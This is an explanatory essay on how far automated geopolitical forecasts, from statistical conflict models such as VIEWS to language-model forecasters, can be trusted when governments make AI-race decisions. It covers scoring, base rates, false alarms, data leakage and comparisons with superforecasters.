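# How reliable are automated geopolitical forecasts as inputs to AI race decisions?

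## What is an automated geopolitical forecast, and what AI race decisions could it inform?

An automated geopolitical forecast is a probability that a computer system assigns to a political or military event, such as a coup, a ceasefire, a border clash or a new export ban. The system uses little or no human judgement on the individual question. *Uncomfortable ground truths*, a Brookings think-tank paper on predictive analytics in national security, describes forecasting as an old tradition in the US intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, and says the State Department has since taken it up with its own data centre. The paper also warns that senior leaders may rely on machine estimates of human behaviour without understanding their limits.

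Suppose a government is deciding whether to speed up its work on frontier AI, the most capable AI models anyone can build. An adviser presents an automated forecast that gives a 60% chance that the country's main rival is about to speed up its own work. Whether the forecast is reliable enough to act on depends on how the system produced it and how well the system's earlier probabilities matched what happened. Even if the forecast is sound, the government must still decide whether a rival speeding up is a reason to do the same.

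### The systems and their human competitors

The older approach is the statistical conflict model. Researchers fit a model to records of past violence and data about countries, then use the latest data to predict violence in the months ahead. A prominent example is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) with Uppsala University. Besides past violence, VIEWS also uses data such as socioeconomic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions. It issues new forecasts every month for up to three years ahead. Much of its output is predicted death counts, such as a central estimate of 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026. Its project page also lists probabilities that violence will pass given thresholds, for areas as small as 55 by 55 kilometres in Africa and the Middle East.

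An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and several runs combined, that answers forecasting questions with probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a system adds with an example from property. A firm can predict whether a building will gain value by fitting a model to the prices of similar buildings. If a newspaper then reports that the foundations next door are shifting, the news is clearly bad for the price, but the model has no variable for it. Forecasting from such evidence is called judgmental forecasting, and nearly all questions about an AI race require it. There is no long record of past AI sprints to fit a model to, but there are plenty of speeches, budgets and procurement notices to read.

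In a simulation, a designer assigns each of several language models a country, describes a crisis and offers a menu of moves. The models choose, read one another's choices, and choose again. After many runs, the designer can calculate the share that ended in, say, a blockade. That share measures how often those models reach a blockade in that game. Treating it as the probability of a real blockade requires an argument that real governments would behave as the models do.

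Automated forecasts are usually compared with human ones. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing public test in which language models, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose record is among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments) answer the same questions. Some questions come from conflict data, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, and others come from prediction markets. On these markets, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a contract that pays a dollar and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Prices can move fast, and Alur and colleagues recount that when Elon Musk announced in June 2025 that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, the market's odds of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%.

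Many AI forecasters receive the market price in their instructions, which complicates the comparison. Alur and colleagues advise caution in applying these systems' scores to subjects that have no market price. A rival's secret AI programme is probably one such subject.

### How an AI forecaster arrives at a number

Recent systems vary in design, but according to *LEAP* (2026) they share the same basic steps. They break up the question, search for evidence, forecast several times and combine the results, then adjust the answer. *LEAP* proposes a new method for the last step.

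Before a system can make a forecast, someone has to write a question with a deadline and a test for yes or no. "Is the rival about to speed up?" is too vague. A usable version is "Will the rival's government announce at least $10 billion in new funding for frontier AI before 1 June?" An outsider can check the answer, but the announcement is a proxy for the speed-up that the government using the forecast cares about.

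*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) describes a system that breaks up the question. It runs separate searches for existing forecasts and for factors that could cause or prevent the event, then writes three estimates. The outside view starts from the base rate, which is how often this kind of event happens in comparable cases. The inside view starts from the details of the specific case. For the contrarian view, the system argues against the expected answer.

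*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the search stage in detail. At each step, the model writes down its current probability, its confidence, the evidence on both sides and the questions still open. It then searches the web, opens a page, queries a data source or submits its forecast. It can take at most ten steps. The system repeats the whole process five times from scratch because a single run can go badly wrong.

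One of Murphy's examples shows how far. President Trump had ordered in January 2025 that the Gulf of Mexico become the "Gulf of America", and the question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the new name before 1 July. All five runs began at 50%. One of them fell to 5% after its first search, since attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when it turned up the executive order and the news that Google Maps had changed its label, stayed there through several inconclusive searches, and finally submitted 28%, on the ground that the site uses static map images that take years to update. The other four runs missed the point about the images. The average came to 57%, and the answer was no. Averaging did not rescue the forecast here; the case for it is that nobody knows beforehand which run will be the careful one. (Note also that an official who saw only the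 57% would have had no idea that one run in five stood at 28%.)

The simplest way to combine forecasts from several runs is to take their plain average. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* averages log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which gives more weight to confident estimates. For example, 60% and 98% have a plain average of 79%, but averaging their log-odds gives about 90%. Alur and colleagues add a supervisor, a further model that reads the reasoning behind each run, looks for disagreements and searches again to settle them. They had found that a model told only to weigh up the forecasts did worse than the plain average because it gave outliers too much weight. Murphy tried a similar supervisor method on other questions and it also did worse than the average, so it is not settled whether a supervisor improves on averaging.

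*Adjusting.* Language models hedge. According to Alur and colleagues, an event whose true probability is 85% may get a forecast of 60%. Their remedy is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts and outcomes and then applies

logit(new p) = a × logit(old p) + b,

where logit is the log-odds. If a is above 1 and b is zero, every forecast moves away from 50%. With a = 2, for instance, a raw 55% comes out as 60% and a raw 90% as almost 99%. The 60% on the minister's desk could therefore have been 55% one step earlier, and the case for the change rests on the new question resembling the old ones.

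### Scores, calibration and base rates

Forecasters are mostly judged by the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

Suppose a state mobilises its army in 10 of 100 diplomatic crises. A forecaster who says 10% every time receives a penalty of 0.81 for each of the ten mobilisations and 0.01 for each of the other ninety cases. The penalties total 9, so the score, which is their average, is 0.09. The forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but the forecasts don't distinguish the ten crises that involve mobilisation from the other ninety.

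Suppose a second forecaster gives 50% to twenty of the crises, including all ten that end in mobilisation, and 0% to the rest. Calibration is again perfect, but the score drops to 0.05 because discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, has improved. A standard decomposition of the Brier score is miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term b(1−b) that depends only on the base rate b. The first forecaster's score is 0 − 0 + 0.09, and the second's is 0 − 0.04 + 0.09. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) cautions that such decompositions suit repeated forecasts of one class of event, such as rain, and do not carry over easily to a tournament that mixes elections with wars and share prices.

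A raw Brier score means little by itself because it depends partly on the base rate. A forecaster who always gives the base rate as the probability scores 0.09 when one case in ten is an event, 0.25 when half are, and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is. A score of 0.09 would therefore be very good if half the cases were events, but it takes no skill beyond knowing the base rate if one in ten is. Murphy found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance, so he compared his system with each rival on the questions that both had answered. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposed the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, because squared probabilities are hard to read. The index turns 0.25 into 50% and 0.09 into 70%. These percentages are easier to read, but a forecaster who always says 10% still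 gets 70% when one case in ten is an event.

All of these measures need many forecasts. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *War and Misperception* (1988) that a statesman who expects something to happen nine times in ten may have judged correctly even if, on one occasion, it doesn't happen. Similarly, if a government acts on the 60% forecast and its rival then does nothing, the government has learned very little about the forecasting system.

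### The decisions, and the beliefs behind them

Jervis begins *Hypotheses on Misperception* by observing that an actor deciding how to behave has to predict how others will act and how that will affect the things it values. This applies to each choice a government faces in an AI race.

| Decision | The belief it needs | A question a system could take |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the national programme | Intention: does the rival mean to speed up? Capability: could it get ahead? | Will the rival start a training run above a given size this year? |
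| Restrain it, alone or by agreement | Response: would the rival hold back too, or use the time to overtake? | If this country delays its next model by six months, will the rival delay as well? |
| Share safety research or incident reports | Intention and response: what would the rival do with them, and would it share in return? | If this country publishes its incident reports, will the rival publish its own? |
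| Monitor the rival | Capability: what could it build unseen, and how quickly? | Will a given data centre be running by the spring? |
| Obstruct it, by export controls or sabotage | Response: would it slow down, retaliate or redouble its efforts? | If controls tighten, will the rival raise its chip subsidies? |

Several of these call for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, rather than a plain prediction.

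Whether to sprint or hold back depends on the stakes as well as on p, the probability that the rival will sprint. Let L be the extra loss from holding back when the rival sprints, and C the extra loss from sprinting when the rival would have held back. If the decision doesn't affect what the rival does, sprinting is the better bet when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is when p is above C/(C + L). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, and a forecast of 60% favours sprinting. If a needless sprint is twice as bad as falling behind, the threshold is 67%, and the same forecast favours holding back.

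*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the US margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates held that if the Soviets built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A perfect forecast of the Soviet programme would not have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about L.

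Officials also choose which questions to ask. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. The memo covered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built. It favoured building, but left out the case in which neither country built.

### Misperception and the security dilemma

The inequality above treats the rival's choice as fixed, but usually the rival is watching too and may speed up because its opponent has.

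In a race, a misperception is a wrong belief about a rival's capabilities or intentions that affects what a state does. Jervis uses the word more broadly, to include mistakes about consequences and about how others will react. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) describes several ways such errors can lead to war, including military overconfidence, arms races, pre-emptive strikes and failure to prepare for a threat that turns out to be real.

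In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended. Knowing that a rival is peaceful today would not be enough to resolve the dilemma. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that a state can't rule out that others will turn aggressive later, or guarantee that it will stay peaceful itself. AI programmes can plausibly serve both defence and attack too, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's.

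Jervis contrasts two models of conflict that call for different responses to a rival that looks hostile. In the spiral model, inspired by the First World War, two states with bridgeable differences exaggerate each other's hostility, and threats make matters worse. In the deterrence model, inspired by the Second, an aggressor underestimates other states' will to fight and reads concessions as weakness, so making them worsens the conflict. Jervis adds that neither war fits its model especially well. He thinks people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about what a particular state wants.

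Suppose the 60% forecast comes true and the rival speeds up. The right response depends on the rival's motive, but the probability is the same whatever the motive. Speeding up in return would confirm the fears of a rival that is afraid of falling behind, while restraint would give the lead to one that wants to dominate. Jervis notes that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that behaviour alone rarely shows which. Trying to obstruct the rival raises the same difficulty. Writing about Iran and North Korea in *Psychology and Security*, Jervis argues that where conciliation and security guarantees could end a weapons programme, sanctions and threats are likely to make the state want the weapon more.

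Arming without judging a rival's intentions can make a peaceful rival feel threatened. Richard Perle, later a US assistant secretary of defense, argued that when in doubt about the Soviets, America should build up its arms, because if they were aggressive it would need the weapons, and if they were not it would only have wasted money. Jervis cites this as an example of a common error, in which peaceful statesmen assume that others understand their motives and will not feel threatened. In the inequality, Perle sets C far too low because he counts the money but not the other side's reaction.

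The opposite mistake is to see every escalating rivalry as a spiral. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor, but Jervis thinks the escalation mostly revealed a real clash over China that better mutual understanding would not have removed.

On balance, he judges that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. One reason he gives is that threatening acts, such as crises and new weapons, are dramatic and attract attention, while cooperative acts can seem like non-events. For example, the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression in the West. An AI forecaster that bases its estimate on press reports starts from a record with the same bias toward threatening acts.

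## How well do machines forecast wars and crises?

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts deaths in armed conflict by place and month, so anyone can compare a forecast of violence with what happened. This makes war one of the better tests of how well automated systems forecast political events. There is no similar monthly count for AI races. Among automated systems, statistical conflict models have the longest run of published results.

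### What VIEWS predicts

VIEWS forecasts deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. It gives a figure for every country each month, and for each cell of a finer grid covering Africa and the Middle East.

In late 2025 PRIO published the ten highest expected death tolls for 2026, with Ukraine first, Palestine/Israel second and Sudan third. It added that VIEWS had correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Long wars stay on such lists for years, so repeating the previous year's list would also get many of the countries right. PRIO didn't compare VIEWS with that method in its announcement.

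The figures for 2026 lean towards calm. In all three countries at the top of the list, the forecast is well below the deaths already recorded for 2025 when PRIO published it: 28,300 against 59,600 in Ukraine, 7,700 against about 14,000 in Palestine/Israel, and 4,300 against about 7,200 in Sudan. Part of the reason is that a central estimate averages over futures in which the war stops. (The Sudan figure had more than doubled in a month as the fighting there got worse, so the model does react, but to violence that has already begun.)

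Iran was not among the ten, so an official who saw only the list would have had no warning before the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February 2026. The list doesn't show whether VIEWS missed that war, because it gives expected deaths, and a small chance of a very large toll can still average out to a low number.

The VIEWS team had already tried to make forecasts include small chances of disaster. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. The teams used data up to April 2024 to predict deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. For each place and month, they could submit between 15 and 1,000 draws from the range of possible death counts instead of a single number. If 10 draws in 1,000 show more than a hundred deaths, the forecast gives that outcome a 1% chance.

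A single expected death toll can describe very different risks. An expected toll of 1.2 deaths fits a place where one or two people are almost certain to die, but it also fits a place with a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, which is the kind of risk early warning is mostly about.

Germany's foreign ministry helped to fund the contest. According to one entry, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), the organisers stored the submissions securely until the outcomes were known, so no team could adjust its forecasts afterwards. But twelve months is a short test. Hegre and colleagues expected scores to vary considerably over time, so they also asked for forecasts of each year from 2018 to 2023. Those years add data but are a weaker test, because everyone already knew the outcomes.

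### Old wars and new ones

An earlier VIEWS competition asked teams to predict the change in deaths. Hegre and colleagues report that a forecast of no change, the simplest possible entry, beat most of the models on common measures of accuracy. Some complex models beat it, but even sophisticated ones tended to miss outbreaks of violence in places that had been peaceful.

A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat because most places are quiet most of the time. In the VIEWS data, 87% of country-months and 99% of the monthly records for grid cells have no deaths. A model that predicts a little violence in many places loses accuracy in nearly all of them and is roughly right in only a few. In places already at war, last month's violence also predicts next month's fairly well. Two of the entries in the later contest used little besides each country's own recent death counts. Their designers acknowledged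 that one can't predict a change of trend and the other can't predict an outbreak.

Researchers have a good explanation for why violence persists, which they call the conflict trap. *The Currents of Conflict* (Von der Maase, 2025) reviews the mechanisms: weapons stay in circulation, veterans struggle to return to civilian life, investors leave, and people who profit from the fighting obstruct peace. It cites a finding that a conflict can raise the risk of further conflict by up to 20% in the first year, with traces still visible 25 years later.

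Von der Maase then tested how well past violence alone could predict future violence. For every cell in Africa, he fitted two smooth curves to the record of deaths from 1990 to 2014, one for the slow trend and one for the fast trend. He did the same for violence in the surrounding area, extended all the curves over the next three years, and fed four of the resulting measures to a standard machine-learning method. The model had no information about income, government or geography beyond where the deaths had occurred. He used two scores to compare its forecasts for 2015–2017 with those of a 2019 version of VIEWS.

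The first score, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen cell-month with violence than to a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The second, average precision, uses a list of all the cell-months ranked from the riskiest down. For each violent cell-month, it takes the share of entries up to and including that one that were violent, and the score is the mean of those shares. A random ranking scores about the base rate.

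| Model | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| VIEWS baseline | 0.63 | 0.049 |
| Baseline plus conflict history | 0.89 | 0.225 |
| All VIEWS themes in one model | 0.91 | 0.245 |
| Best VIEWS ensemble | 0.95 | 0.277 |
| Von der Maase, past violence only | 0.93 | 0.270 |

Adding conflict history to the baseline more than quadrupled average precision. Adding all the other data VIEWS had collected raised it only from 0.225 to 0.245. A model using four measures of past violence performed almost as well as the best ensemble, which used hundreds more variables, and outperformed it in the first three months of the forecast.

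Poverty and bad government may still matter, because they may have caused the past violence that the model uses to predict more of it. Von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, points out that recent deaths may also stand in for things nobody measures well, such as a collapse of local authority or a failing ceasefire. Economic and institutional data change slowly and are often available only once a year, so researchers can use them to identify fragile countries but not to predict the month in which violence will break out.

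Machine forecasts are weaker when conflicts change quickly. The final model in *The Currents of Conflict* uses only one fast-changing curve, which tracks violence in and around a cell and is informative for only about seven months. After that, the forecast relies on slow trends spanning six to ten years. The model did well for January to March 2015 but much worse in April. It missed fighting that had spread in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan. It also gave false alarms in north-eastern Nigeria, where the army had pushed the armed group Boko Haram back into a forest. Violence later returned to the region, so the model's long-run estimate of danger there was sound even though its April forecast was wrong.

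A model can score well overall and still have little skill at predicting new wars, because most of the violent months in the test belong to wars that were already going on. A fair test of predicting new wars would score a model only on places that had been at peace.

### One alarm in seven

The same forecasts in the table have an AUC of 0.93, which looks excellent, and an average precision of 0.27, which looks poor.

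Take 10,000 cell-months, of which 1%, or 100, are violent. An AUC of 0.93 means that, on average, 7% of the peaceful ones rank above a violent one. But 7% of 9,900 is 693. With only 100 violent cell-months to find, a few hundred misplaced peaceful ones are enough to swamp them. Average precision is low because it counts those false alarms against the small number of real events, whereas the AUC counts them against the huge number of peaceful cases. (An average precision of 0.27 is still some 27 times what a random ranking would get.)

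The same arithmetic applies to any warning of a rare event. Suppose 1% of cases end in the onset of a war. A system catches 80% of the onsets and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. Out of 1,000 cases:

- 10 are onsets, and the system catches 8 of them.
- 990 are not, and the system gives an alarm in about 50 of them.

That makes about 58 alarms, of which 8 are right, or roughly one in seven. In general, with base rate b, share of events caught r and false-alarm rate f,

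P(event given an alarm) = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Here that is 0.008 / 0.0575, or about 14%. The system is right in about 95% of all cases, but a system that never gave an alarm would be right in 99%.

How often an alarm is right depends as much on the base rate as on the quality of the system. If 10% of cases were onsets, the same system's alarms would be right nearly two times in three. At a base rate of 1%, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to below 1% for an alarm to be more likely right than wrong.

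An alarm that is right one time in seven can still be useful. It raises the estimated risk from 1% to 14%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%. By the rule given earlier for a sprint, C/(C + L), acting at 14% makes sense only if failing to act when the threat is real does at least about six times as much harm as acting when it isn't. An aid agency that moves food stocks towards a border may well meet that condition. Von der Maase argues that false alarms in conflict forecasting often mark places where the danger was real but conflict didn't break out, so the resources are not always wasted. That argument is weaker for a government that responds to a false alarm by arming, because its response may create the danger.

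A model can also raise an alarm when its predicted probability of violence is low. Von der Maase had to set the alarm threshold at 6% to produce about as many alarms as there had been violent cells in the last month of training data. A map of those alarms therefore includes places where the model's estimates made peace far more likely than violence.

### Language models in the Middle East war of 2026

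When two states are massing forces but nobody has died, a statistical conflict model that relies on death counts has no data to use, but a language model can use reports of the buildup. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five language models on the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

The researchers chose 11 points in time between 27 February, the day before the strikes, and 6 March. For each, they wrote three to five questions with checkable answers, 42 in all, such as whether Iran would retaliate or whether gas prices would rise sharply. The models couldn't search, so they worked from a set of news articles meant to include only those published before the point in question. These came from a pool that grew from 158 articles to 1,787. Each model analysed the situation and gave a probability. The war began after the models' training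 data ended, so they couldn't have memorised the outcome.

The average score was 0.72. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, so 0.72 does not mean that 72% of the answers were correct. A forecast of 80% for an event that happened scores 0.8, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.5. The five models' scores ranged from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash.

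Unlike the Brier score, this measure favours overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.58, while one who says 100% can expect 0.70. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the 70% forecast does better, with an expected score of 0.21 against 0.30. Li and colleagues acknowledge that confident styles can inflate the results, so GPT-5.4's last place may partly reflect caution.

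The differences between subjects were about as large as those between models.

| Subject of the questions | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak and first strikes | 13 | 0.74 |
| Widening of the war | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signalling and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

When Qatar stopped producing liquefied gas, the models gave high probabilities to a jump in gas prices (average score 0.88) and to importers looking for other suppliers (0.91). Both are fairly mechanical consequences of losing a large supplier, since buyers then bid for the gas that is left.

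The models were much worse at predicting what governments and institutions would choose to do. After damage to the Natanz nuclear site, they gave an average probability of about 82% that Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments, but it had not done so by the study's cutoff. On whether bodies such as the EU or the UN would push for negotiations after Iran apologised to its neighbours, their average score was 0.33, well below the score for answering 50% every time.

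Political talk can mislead a model, as forecasts about Britain showed. Britain stayed out of the strikes, although opposition politicians, including Nigel Farage, were loudly urging the government to join. Gemini put the chance of direct British involvement at about 65% and cited that pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put it at about 18% and cited Britain's decision not to take part in the first strikes and its lack of warships in the Gulf.

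Li and colleagues conclude that the models are better at tracing the effects of a disruption than at reading ambiguous strategic intent. The evidence is consistent with this but thin. It compares nine questions on economics with seven on political signalling, all from one week of one war, and the questions were not equally hard. Almost anyone would have guessed, for example, that attacks on tankers would unsettle the oil market. Some answers may have changed later, because the researchers counted anything that had not happened by their cut-off as a "no", with a window of at least a week.

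On 27 February, the eve of the war, the models' forecasts averaged an 81% chance of direct American strikes, which came the next day. On a separate question about whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, the average was 52%. GPT-5.4's estimates were 75% for strikes and 60% for the diplomatic path. The two outcomes are not strict opposites, but the estimates are hard to reconcile, and an official who asked only one of the questions would have come away with a very different picture depending on which one it was.

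The researchers also asked the models at every stage how the conflict might end. Before the strikes, all the models predicted a fairly quick resolution, with the American build-up serving as pressure for a deal. In the first phase, which included the opening strikes, GPT-5.4 predicted a tactical de-escalation within one to four weeks, and Gemini predicted a decisive window of two to four weeks. By 6 March, Gemini was predicting three to six months of hostilities, and Claude's forecast had changed from a ceasefire framework in two to eight weeks to a formal one in six to twelve weeks. Nobody could score these timelines when the paper appeared on 18 March, because the war was still going on. But the models lengthened them only after the war had spread to nine countries and shut down energy production, and a government would have needed the longer estimates at the start.

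### Places the models know by reputation

The Middle East war was among the most heavily reported events of the year, and language models may do worse on conflicts that get less coverage. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) calculated the number of English-language news articles per recorded conflict event in 22 countries. Israel had 63.9 articles per event, more than 200 times Myanmar's 0.29.

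Nemkova then gave two language models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths would rise at least 30% above the recent level. In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama answered yes in all 210 cases, though deaths rose that much in only 53. In the four with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases, so it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

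This part of the test is harsh. A model given only the word "Somalia" and a pair of dates cannot tell whether conflict is rising or falling, so a fixed answer per country may be close to the best it can do. But the models did worse when Nemkova added counts of recent conflict events to the question. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of events caught, Llama fell from 0.374 to 0.252 and GPT-4o from 0.333 to 0.168. A simple regression given eleven measures of recent violence, but not the country's name, scored 0.402. Answering yes every time scored 0.333.

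The comparison still slightly favors the regression, which had more recent data that covered deaths as well as events. Both language models date from 2024, and Nemkova didn't test newer reasoning models or systems that search the news, so the results don't show how well today's AI forecasters perform. They do identify a failure worth checking for, which is that a model may rely on a country's reputation instead of forecasting. A search tool helps only if the relevant news was reported, and English-language coverage of Myanmar has gaps.

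Models can also misread the reports they are given. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had small open models sort descriptions of violent events in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories, such as battles and attacks on civilians. All the models were less accurate on Cameroon than on Nigeria. Inserting phrases that cast one side as illegitimate changed up to 67% of a model's classifications for Cameroon and up to 34% for Nigeria. These models were much smaller than those a government would use, and they were classifying events, not forecasting them. But an AI forecaster also has to interpret reports of this kind, including carefully worded ones from a rival's official media.

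### How tests on past events leak answers

The quickest way to test a forecasting system is to ask about past events, but this is unreliable for language models because their training data may contain the answer. A model asked in 2026 to "forecast" whether Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022 has been trained on many accounts of the invasion. Telling it to ignore them doesn't work well. Li and colleagues cite research showing that models told to pretend ignorance don't behave like models that lack the information. They also cite audits of popular question-and-answer tests, which found leakage of between 1% and 45%.

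If the test events happen after the training data ends, the model can't have learned their outcomes in training, but the documents it receives during the test may still reveal them. News sites update their pages, so an article dated Monday may contain facts from Thursday.

Later information seems to have leaked into the Middle East study despite its precautions. Its appendix prints Claude's answer to a question dated 28 February, about whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes. The answer lists Iranian missile attacks on American bases as already reported, and names Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, which the study's timeline puts on 3 March. Claude gave retaliation a probability of 95%, the highest of the four answers printed there. The researchers had filtered articles by time of publication, but in many cases they extracted the text from the live page, so later updates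 are a likely cause. One answer doesn't show how widespread the leakage was, but it does mean that the average of 0.72 may be somewhat too high and that a cut-off date doesn't always prevent leakage.

Leakage can't explain every result. Nemkova's test months (late 2023 to early 2026) overlap with the models' training data, but a model recalling outcomes would be unlikely to have given the same answer every month.

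Statistical models have a milder version of the problem. Von der Maase kept 2015–2017 out of the training data and chose his settings on earlier years, which is good practice. Still, anyone who designs a conflict model in the 2020s knows how those years went and which methods have done well on them. Forecasts locked in before the events, as in the VIEWS challenge, avoid this problem. But a live test of twelve-month forecasts takes at least twelve months, and by then developers have usually replaced the language models that took part.

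### Great powers, where there is little to count

All these methods need past cases, and relations between great powers provide very few. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) shows how forecasting suffers when the record has few cases. The study classified every month from January 1990 to July 2025 as peace, escalation, war or de-escalation for 191 countries. It then dropped the countries that had hardly ever left a single category, nearly all of them peaceful, because their records varied too little to learn from, which left 86 countries.

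The paper compares two ways of forecasting. The first counts how often a country has moved from one state to another and uses those frequencies as probabilities. If a country has never gone from peace to escalation, the estimated probability that it will do so is zero. The second method, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible futures that should contain the true one a chosen share of the time, say 80%, even if the model of conflict is wrong. Across the 86 countries, these sets contained the true outcome about as often as intended.

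The researchers then tested both methods on Sweden, which had been at peace for all 420 months (35 years). The counting method could predict only more peace. The conformal method produced a set with many paths into conflict, and the set looked much the same when the researchers gave the method only six months of peace.

Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals have gone 80 years without fighting each other, and that the risk of war is the same every year. An annual risk of 3.7% would still leave a 5% chance of such a long peace, since 0.963 to the power of 80 is about 0.05. The record is therefore compatible with any annual risk from almost zero to nearly 4%. Over a decade, that range runs from almost no chance of war to almost one in three. A forecaster can narrow the range by adding other pairs of rivals, but the result then depends on which pairs count as comparable, which can't be determined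 from the data. Nor could anyone check the forecast in time to use it. If the forecast for one pair of states were 1% a year, neither a war nor a century of peace would be very surprising.

Automated forecasts have an even shorter record on AI races. If the pattern in the Middle East study holds there, a government should expect them to help more with predicting whether a chip shortage will delay a rival's data centre than whether the rival's leaders will respond to an export ban by speeding up AI development. The chip question is about supply, like the ones about Qatari gas, while the question about leaders is closer to asking whether Iran would abandon its treaty commitments. The rival may also be trying to deceive, which makes its leaders' response harder to predict.

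## Are AI forecasters as accurate as the best human forecasters?

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best people on short-range questions with clear answers. Two public contests compare them directly, and neither now shows a statistically significant difference. As recently as the second quarter of 2025, human professionals still easily beat the AI forecasters. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks language models are now close to the best humans on social and political questions, a year after judging that they couldn't compete (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Scott Alexander goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, though he considers them unproven on what-if questions and AI progress.

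### A tie with the superforecasters of 2024

ForecastBench has two types of question, dataset and market, which count equally towards the overall score. A program generates the dataset questions from templates, using data series such as conflict counts, share prices and economic statistics. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often concern one-off events.

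In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July a system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first AI to do so. Cassi's system works much like those described earlier.

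FRI tested whether each leading system's overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, if the two were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. But a p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a small real difference would often produce the same result. FRI describes the figures as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

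The humans in this comparison made their forecasts once, in July 2024. The AI systems of 2026 answered different questions, so FRI has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster was more accurate than the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the data, gives scores for the 57 market questions in the human round that had been settled by August 2026. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220.

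The AI therefore ranks higher on market questions because Cassi's lead over the market was about 0.005 larger than the humans' lead, which was measured two years earlier. The 95% intervals are much wider than this difference: −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the humans and −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi. The method also assumes that beating the market by a given amount took as much skill in 2024 as in 2026. If traders now use AI and this has made prices more accurate, the same lead takes more skill today, and the comparison understates the AI's skill relative to the humans'.

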